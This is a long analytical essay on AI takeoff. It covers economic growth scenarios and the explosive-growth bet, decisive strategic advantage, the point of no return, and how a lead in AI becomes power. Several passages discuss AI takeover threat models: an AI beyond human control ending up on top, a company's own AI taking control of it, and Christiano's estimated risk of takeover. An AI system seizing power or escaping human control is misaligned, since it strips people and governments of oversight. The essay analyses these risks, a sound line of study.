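|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people actually use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
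| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
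| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The extreme scenario's gain in GDP is about twenty times the modest one's because differences in three inputs multiply. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect two and a half times as much work, people use it on three times as large a share of that work, and the gain from each use, measured in logarithms, is nearly three times as large. A forecaster who is somewhat more optimistic than a colleague about each input will therefore be much more optimistic about the gain in GDP.

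Simpler methods also give different answers depending on their inputs. Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by working out how much of the economy it would affect and how much it would save there. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7.

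The gain in Anthropic's model depends partly on factors other than AI, such as the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21 percent higher if the supply of capital responds sluggishly to higher returns, and 43 percent higher if investors will supply any amount at today's return. Korinek and colleagues also treat a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a person as poor substitutes, with the same elasticity of 0.5 that they use between different tasks. That seems too pessimistic for routine work, where a client may not care who did the review, and a higher elasticity would raise the gain.

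The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. In the model, AI also has little effect on research, because physical tasks limit research and the model omits some of the feedback from research to automation. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. The typical respondent expected AI to be capable but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do.

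### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent would require five things to be true at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automated. Somebody would have to buy the output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the economy largely unharmed. And AI would have to automate research, causing technology to improve explosively.

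The historical record is evidence against fast, economy-wide automation. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) attributed the slow gains from electricity to the layout of factories, whose owners had arranged every machine around one large engine and its belts. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor without rearranging its machines.

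The best reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI agent could study how a company works, write the software to connect its systems, and run the new process alongside the old one until managers trusted it. New companies could avoid the need to reorganise by building around AI from the start. This is a serious reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, particularly in office work. The argument is much weaker where the delay comes from a licensing board, a liability rule or the time needed to build a hospital.

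Spending patterns can limit growth because growth comes to depend on the things AI has not made cheap. Moll and Imas's examples are messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs. A relational good is one that people want partly because a person provides it, such as a sermon or a haircut from a familiar barber.

Robots that could fix pipes in old houses would answer much of this objection, because they would automate many messy jobs. Relational work would remain, but it could absorb the people AI had displaced, which is the more favourable case in the bottleneck model. Land and minerals are different because displaced workers cannot substitute for them. If they were a fixed tenth of the economy's inputs and AI made everything else unlimited, output could rise tenfold but not a hundredfold. A tenfold rise would still permit 15 years of growth at 16.6 percent a year, so scarce land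 looks more like a reason to expect growth to slow eventually than a reason to rule out double-digit growth by 2041.

An older worry is that automation would leave too few buyers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that full automation would ultimately send a mass-market economy into decline because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could grow, doubted that consumers could afford the products if robots cut wages while the boom raised the cost of energy and materials.

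Every dollar of output is also somebody's income, so demand fails only if the people who receive the money neither spend nor invest it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is about what it would have been without AI, and capital income is 81 percent higher. Workers as a group could therefore buy roughly what they would have bought anyway, although the total pay of cognitive workers falls by 31 percent. Replacing that lost pay would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP. But Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that unemployed people cut their spending and put others out of work, so their model can't be used to dismiss Ford's argument.

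Firms are investing in AI, and Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, reports that it is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how much growth would justify this spending. Their scenarios imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The width of that range suggests that investment gives only a rough indication of how much growth investors expect.

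Cyberattacks would need to be extraordinarily destructive to stop a growth explosion directly. Shutting down a third of the economy for a month would reduce that year's output by just under 3 percent. Growth of 15 percent would fall to about 12, and growth the following year would be higher as work resumed. More plausibly, a few bad attacks would persuade banks, power companies and their regulators to keep AI away from important systems, which would slow automation. AI can also find and repair the weaknesses that attackers use, so better AI might make this problem larger or smaller.

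Technology could advance explosively if AI greatly increases the cognitive labour available for research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does most of the thinking, a century of technological progress might take only a decade. A century of 2 percent growth multiplies output by about seven, so achieving the same increase in ten years would require growth of 22 percent a year, which is possible only if production and demand keep pace. The paper expects a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and these may be the fields that matter most for living standards. Tadepalli's estimate of a 50 percent chance of a software intelligence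 explosion covers only AI research, where experiments are comparatively quick.

Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold is too strong for a short burst of growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, adopting AI quickly and building the machines to run it are enough to make GDP grow by 15.4 percent in a year. AI handles only 30 percent of work in that scenario, and the stock of ideas grows by 2.0 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent without AI. The claim is more convincing for growth that continues for a decade or more, because adoption can only happen once and something else has to drive growth afterwards.

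### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on explosive growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Imas is not a party to the bet, although his essay with Moll says "we have put money on this".

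The bet compares each quarter with the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as a qualifying quarter appears in the official data. MacAskill's side would probably win in early 2030 under Anthropic's extreme scenario, because the scenario's growth rate converts to an ordinary annual rate of about 16 percent per person.

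At odds of four to one, the bet is fair to somebody who thinks explosive growth is 20 percent likely. If the five assumptions were all necessary and independent, each would have to be about 72 percent likely to give that figure. They aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also be better at helping companies adopt it. All five are therefore more likely to hold than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

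The stakes are only a rough guide to what each side believes. Moll could think the chance is 19 percent and MacAskill 21, or they could think it is 1 and 90. People who expect explosive growth may also have a reason to refuse odds that look fair, because they would win only if the world suddenly became much richer, and money could then be worth less to them.

### What the US figures show in late 2026

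Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives the government's revised estimate for the third quarter as 4.3 percent. Judged by the second-quarter figure, AI was adding nothing to normal growth of about 2 percent, but the third-quarter rate already matched Moll and Imas's baseline.

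On the day of the weak second-quarter figure, Cathie Wood of the investment firm ARK Invest predicted that AI would probably push real growth into double digits. She pointed out that use of AI, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), had grown 25-fold in a year. But ARK's reasoning, as Huxiu describes it, adds productivity growth of 5 to 7 percent to labour force growth of about 1 percent, which gives only 6 to 8 percent. Token use is also a poor guide to output, because some of the increase comes from jobs that weren't worth doing when tokens were expensive.

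Productivity figures are also inconclusive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. CSIS, a think tank, warns in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* against crediting AI with productivity gains that may not last. The Congressional Budget Office has already begun to assume that AI will raise output per worker, and CSIS calculates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent gains prove temporary.

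Economists disagree about how much AI investment added to growth in 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates 0.4 percentage points, or 0.6 after correcting official figures that undercount computer equipment. Goldman Sachs economists put it at zero, because imports offset the spending. Both estimates measure growth from building AI, so they are little help in judging how much growth comes from using it.

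Many firms use AI, but for little of their work. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures count even firms that use AI for just a few letters a week, so Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI in only a tenth of the work where it could help.

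Few companies report much financial benefit from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Storm, in *Russell's Teapot*, a polemic against the AI industry, cites a survey in which about 80 percent of 6,000 firms reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. For much of that period, AI agents could not yet do long tasks. Profits are also an imperfect measure of AI's benefits, since a technology that every competitor adopts may lower prices for customers without raising profits.

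All these figures are consistent with Moll and Imas's expectations, but also with a coming explosion. Anthropic's three scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026, and before then their GDP figures differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent. Nearly all the divergence comes after 2027. The swing in growth between the second and third quarters changed the level of GDP by about 0.7 percent, which is more than enough to hide a difference of a few tenths.

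The scenarios should differ visibly in AI adoption before they do in GDP. On the curves Korinek and colleagues use, people did 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. By January 2028 the share would be about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI would largely miss this difference. Measuring it would require asking people how much of each kind of work they do with AI and how much time it saves them.

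## Strategic definitions: decisive advantage and the point of no return

Strategic definitions measure takeoff by its effect on power. Takeoff in this sense begins while several states and companies can keep one another in check, and ends when one of them, or an AI system, could overpower all the others. AI ability and economic output matter only as means of gaining that power.

Strategic definitions usually end takeoff when an actor gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition of this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it. For example, a company that could take over the world but prefers to cure diseases still has it. If the company did take over, Bostrom would call the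 result a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

That decision-maker might not be human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy, but that an AI beyond human control might end up at the top instead.

Because the definition concerns what an actor could do, people disagree about whether anyone has ever met it. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant suggested that the United States met it just after building the first atomic bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.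 KatjaGrace, who led the discussion, found American domination plausible but thought a small group within the country would have struggled to seize that power.

### Why a faster takeoff favours one project

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. In earlier races, such as those for nuclear weapons and rockets, the second country was usually months or years behind the first. Suppose the gap is six months. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has superintelligence before its rival has started, and can use it to stop the rival. If takeoff lasts 20 years, the rival starts when the leader is only a fortieth of the way through. If it lasts several months, the leader might or might not get far enough ahead to stop the rival.

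According to a blog's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom expected progress to become exponential once a system did most of the work of improving itself, which would make the leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

Christiano, commenting in the 2014 reading group, agreed that very fast change would probably give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times more productive, and would still produce only a modest fraction of world output at 10,000 times. Another participant objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the main armies or steal what others made. Christiano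 replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to lose their own.

He allowed one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. He thought this not very likely, because the change would have to take people by surprise, and said that clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely.

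### Kokotajlo's argument from a slower takeoff

Christiano has said he expects a future like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that description and argued that such a future would still carry at least a 30 percent chance of one project gaining the ability to dominate the world.

Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The Germany of 1939, for example, would very likely have defeated every country of 1910 combined. So if progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be as decisive as a 30-year lead used to be, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

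This historical step is weaker than it sounds, because a German army stranded in 1910 would soon have run short of modern supplies such as spare parts and aviation fuel. But the argument doesn't depend on the German example. Kokotajlo also points out that the best naval fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

Kokotajlo argued that a project wouldn't have to discover more than the rest of the world combined to gain a decisive advantage. This answers the common objection that no project could. If every project can use public discoveries and the leader keeps its own secret, the leader has more ideas to use than any single rival, even though the rest of the world finds far more in total. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, which would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain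 failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo argued that secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose projects normally gain ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, a rival can cover the same 30 ideas in under four months, and the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

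Whether a lead shrinks in this way depends on what causes the acceleration. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach the motorway. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and if it supplies 90 percent of the leader's new ideas, the gap in time closes quickly. A lead is therefore more likely to last if each project's own AI drives its progress.

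Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong but kept its conclusion. He thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company gaining control of the US government, never fighting it. The company would use lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, usually after its own AI had taken control of it.

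### What a six-month lead is worth

If technology advances at *m* times its old rate, an actor *L* calendar years ahead has a lead equal to *L* × *m* years of progress at the old rate.

| Lead in calendar time | *m* = 10 | *m* = 50 | *m* = 100 | *m* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
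| 3 years | 30 years | 150 years | 300 years | 600 years |

Cotra writes that a country would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if a six-month lead in AI meant a lead of centuries in weapons technology. A lead of one century would require *m* to be 200, and two centuries would require 400. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects something like a century of progress in a decade, so *m* would be 10 and a six-month lead in AI would mean a lead of only five years in technology. Even if the world went from the technology of 2100 to that of 2200 in two years, a six-month lead would mean only 25 years. A lead of centuries is therefore plausible only if takeoff is so fast that superintelligence produces in weeks or months what would have taken people hundreds of years.

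A decisive advantage might not take centuries, however. If 30 years is enough, as Kokotajlo argued, a six-month lead would be enough at *m* = 60. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years, but in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so his figures are three times too high.

The formula applies only to a lead that still exists at the faster pace. Suppose a country gets six months ahead before technology accelerates, and public discoveries then speed up everyone's progress by a factor of 200. Its lead still equals six months of progress at the old rate, and its rivals can close it in about 22 hours. The formula also assumes that *m* is constant. If *m* rose steadily from 1 to 200 over the six months, the lead would equal about 50 years of progress at the old rate instead of 100.

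The relevant *m* is also the one for weapons, which may be far lower than the one for AI software. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that greater intelligence helps a researcher choose better experiments but doesn't make a physical test run any faster. A country that has designed the weapons of 2060 must also build them before they can help it win a war.

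### Outgrowing rivals through industry

A country might also gain a decisive advantage simply by producing far more than everybody else. This would require an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast physical output could grow if machines did all the work. Even with no new technology, output could double roughly every year. Most of the difference from today's growth rate would come from investment, since new factories would no longer lack workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

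Binder concludes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This holds once machines make up most of the economy, which would take a while. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because there are so few robots and machine tools at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in two.

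Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives reasons to expect a slow start. Robot production currently doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearing used in robot joints, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year. That limit is about thirty times current output but far below the tens of millions Binder foresees within a few years. Epoch AI expects it to rise as suppliers respond.

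A fourfold advantage in production remains fourfold if both countries keep doubling at the same rate. To leave its rivals behind, the leader has to grow faster than they do. Forethought, in an essay by Tom Davidson, argues that this could happen because output could pay for more AI workers and robots, so that larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

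*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and doesn't trade with the rest. By the time its economy has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the country has 86 percent of the total. When it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 percent.

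The country has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and says that a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. This comparison works only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because a share of a quarter cannot itself grow eightfold.

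No country makes everything its industries need, so cutting off trade would reduce output. In one of Davidson's examples, output in every country falls to a third of its previous level. That would be ruinous today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle. Countries that are behind can imitate what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies would help them do it. American AI firms would make a lot of money by directing workers in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. For this reason, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the US, even if the US has a large lead in AI. The US government would have to forbid many profitable sales to prevent this, so he thinks a country could probably outgrow the world only through a determined and well-coordinated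 effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the leader would find it easier to keep secrets than Davidson expects, because once AI does all the sensitive research, no human researchers are left to leak it or spy for a rival. The commenter argues that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good reply to the worry about leaked research, but it doesn't apply to exported robots, which foreign engineers could take apart.

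A single company would have less time. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of machinery and a temporary monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. After nine months, the company would have $512 trillion of machinery if the amount doubled every month, but $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. Davidson later wrote that the company's chances looked better if the build-up began after a software intelligence explosion, with much more capable AI managing the build-up.

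Economic dominance might not last, because growth would eventually slow as technology approached its limits, allowing other countries to catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space first. Far more energy is available in space than on Earth, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

The industrial route is slower than one based on secret research, and much easier to see. Rivals could count the new power stations and factories and would notice the export bans. They would probably have years to respond, though it is less clear that they could do so effectively.

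The winner could also be different. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. If one country doubled its robots every 18 months, a rival that started building six months later but doubled its robots every year would catch up within a year of starting. The first country's lead in AI software would then have had very little effect on the outcome.

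### The point of no return

Kokotajlo came to think that decisive advantage was the wrong thing to forecast, because by the time somebody could conquer the world, it might be too late to stop them. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he proposes forecasting the point of no return instead, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. The usual definition is broader and covers all human decisions. The two definitions can give different dates, since a president might still be able to shut down a project long after safety researchers have lost any influence over it.

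He compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that the effects of climate change come so late that people should care about the last time they can act rather than when the damage occurs. For AI, people often treat four different dates as one.

| Date | What has happened | Who could tell at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | An AI system could take control, or enable a person or state to do so | The developer, with good enough tests |
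| Control is lost in practice | Human decisions can no longer change who or what controls the outcome | Possibly nobody |
| Control is visibly lost | An AI or a small group openly overrules governments | Everyone |
| The economy changes | Output grows much faster than it used to | Statisticians, some months later |

The dates don't have to come in this order. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to make it safe, other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them not to. People have already lost control in practice, though an AI might take years to conquer anything.

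In another example, many weaker AI systems are making so much money that politicians will not slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. The economy is changing and people have already lost control, but no existing AI could take over. Kokotajlo also describes a world in which AI is good at little except persuasion. Propaganda has made politics so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously, and they lose control well before the economy changes or any AI becomes powerful.

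In arguing against GDP as a measure of takeoff, Kokotajlo also considers what would happen if AI gained the skills that give it power and the skills that raise growth at the same time. AI would then go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply. The point of no return would probably come shortly before the economy changed, so growth statistics would give no useful warning.

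The point of no return has a serious weakness as a definition because nobody can observe it. Its date depends on what people could still have achieved if they had tried. If a researcher found a reliable way to control AI a year after everyone had given up, the point would not have been reached when they gave up. Kokotajlo also accepts that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may have begun long ago. Forecasters would then have no single date to predict unless they agreed on how much influence must be lost, and no one knows how to measure that loss.

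### Christiano's forecast for the coming year

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Patel's introduction describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as calling it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

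His reasoning relies on the research feedback loop, which might produce systems far better than people at almost everything. People would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. He thinks this is possible even for a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

Christiano also said that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Dividing this by the one in three doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence would take over, because the one in three assumes no slowdown, while the 10 percent allows for the chance that developers take precautions. With developers going at full speed, he put the risk significantly above 10 percent. The figures also refer to different dates in the table, since the one in three is about when the capability exists and the 10 percent is about control being lost.

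Christiano's 2018 test, by contrast, is economic. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The forecast of superintelligence in late 2027 is compatible with a slow takeoff in this sense. For example, takeoff would count as slow if world output grew by 3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, by 38 percent in each of the next two years, and then doubled in 2030. An AI could also take control without output ever doubling in a year, in which case the takeoff would be neither slow nor fast under this test.

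The forecast is harder to reconcile with Christiano's reason for expecting a slow takeoff. He argued in 2018 that weaker AI would transform the economy before anyone built the most powerful systems. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, weaker AI will have had very little time to do so. World output is not yet growing at anything close to 19 percent a year. In the same interview, Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue was growing more slowly when METR had found that AI progress had doubled. Christiano's estimate still leaves a two in three chance that superintelligence takes more than a year even without a slowdown, in which case the economy might change first.

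## How institutions turn a capability lead into power, or fail to

A state or company with the best AI gains power from it only by putting it to use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on US-China competition from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival. It would have to find valuable tasks that the AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases the attempt might fail.

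Six steps separate a lead in AI from the kind of power that strategic definitions measure. Each relies on an assumption about institutions.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Keep the lead | The developer can stop rivals from stealing or copying its AI |
| Gain access | Whoever wants the power can use the systems, even if somebody else owns them |
| Adopt | Organisations can change how they work quickly enough to benefit |
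| Build | The country can get chips, electricity and factories, some of them from abroad |
| Overcome rivals' defences | The leader can defeat or get round its rivals' weapons before they react |
| Hold authority at home | The people who are supposed to command the systems really do |

Few actors would need all six. A faction seeking only to take over its own government could do without new factories, and a state that only wanted to get rich might never have to overcome anyone's defences.

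### Keeping the lead

The best public evidence on leads comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which has more direct military uses than most abilities.

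Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla found that the gap resets with every release cycle, so closed models may widen their lead again before then.

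These figures probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because they compare released models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, a rival that matches it three months after release does so seven months after the company's own researchers had it. A seven-month lead may still be too short to matter unless technology is advancing extremely fast.

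Followers can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the publicly released models behind the Pentagon's AI without breaking into any military system. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the sales that help pay for the next one.

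Theft would close the gap much faster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the company limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it would take three months. That limit would not stop someone from walking out with a hard drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and thought that resisting the most capable states would require security that did not yet exist.

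Stolen weights give the thief one model, which soon becomes outdated if the leader keeps improving. Research methods stay useful for longer and are harder to protect, since employees can carry many of them in their heads. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first", so at least some American analysts think theft is a practical way to catch up.

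*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. So far, open-weight models have trailed the leading models by only a short time, which supports the first view. But during that period the leading developers were selling access to most of their best models, and the gap might grow if they stopped.

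### Gaining access to the systems

A country can help invent a technology and still be unable to use it. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 the US Congress barred American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. The British had to build their own bomb, which they first tested in 1952.

Private companies build the best AI systems, so even the government of the leading country may lack access to them. It could buy access, use emergency powers or take over a company, but each of these takes time, and the company's own staff can use the AI in the meantime. If a government spent six months negotiating over a model with a three-month lead, the model it got might be no better than what its rivals could download.

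Governments that rely on foreign AI are in a weaker position because the supplier's government could cut them off. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle powers and great powers will grow for reasons like this. It also warns that the leading powers will struggle to turn an AI advantage into dominance, partly because they will still depend on resources and partners they don't control.

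### Adoption and the rise of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have most of their effect only after many industries have adopted them. In his view, the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology most widely, even if it did not invent it. Ding disputes the common account in which a country becomes a great power by inventing something important, dominating the industry that grows up around it and becoming rich on the profits.

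One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the world's leading economy. By 1914, German companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and many American chemists had trained in Germany. Germany would have been a strong candidate to replace Britain if dominating new industries mattered most.

The American advantage was in machine tools. Earlier in the century, American gunmakers had learned to cut metal parts so uniformly that any part would fit any gun of the same model. Mechanics who moved between firms brought these methods to sewing machines, and later to bicycles and cars. All these industries needed similar lathes and milling machines, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one could sell the solution to the next. British engineers had pioneered many of the tools, but most of British industry was slower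 to adopt interchangeable parts.

Ding attributes the difference mainly to skills and standards. American colleges, helped by federal land grants from 1862, trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and engineering associations agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. This took several decades but did not require the United States to have the world's best scientists.

The case fits Ding's theory, but it can't show that diffusion was the main cause, because the United States also had a larger home market, more land and more raw materials than Germany. The theory is also about long-term economic leadership, which differs from the ability to win a war. A state that wanted to disable its rivals' weapons within a year would not need its whole economy to adopt AI first.

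RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes a similar argument about current policy. It says American national security circles treat AI as a sprint that the first country to build AGI will win within a few years. It forecasts a "diffusion marathon" instead, and mostly discusses how the United States could spread AI through its economy.

Michael Mazarr extends the argument from skills to society as a whole in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026). He thinks a country's success with AI will depend more on how well it handles the social effects than on whether it has the best models. In a RAND podcast (2026), he compares Britain and France in the industrial revolution. He says French scientists were as inventive as British ones, but Britain had more private capital for new ventures, and networks of engineers who experimented with the new techniques. Britain then spent 50 to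 75 years on reforms in areas such as child labour, workers' rights and political representation.

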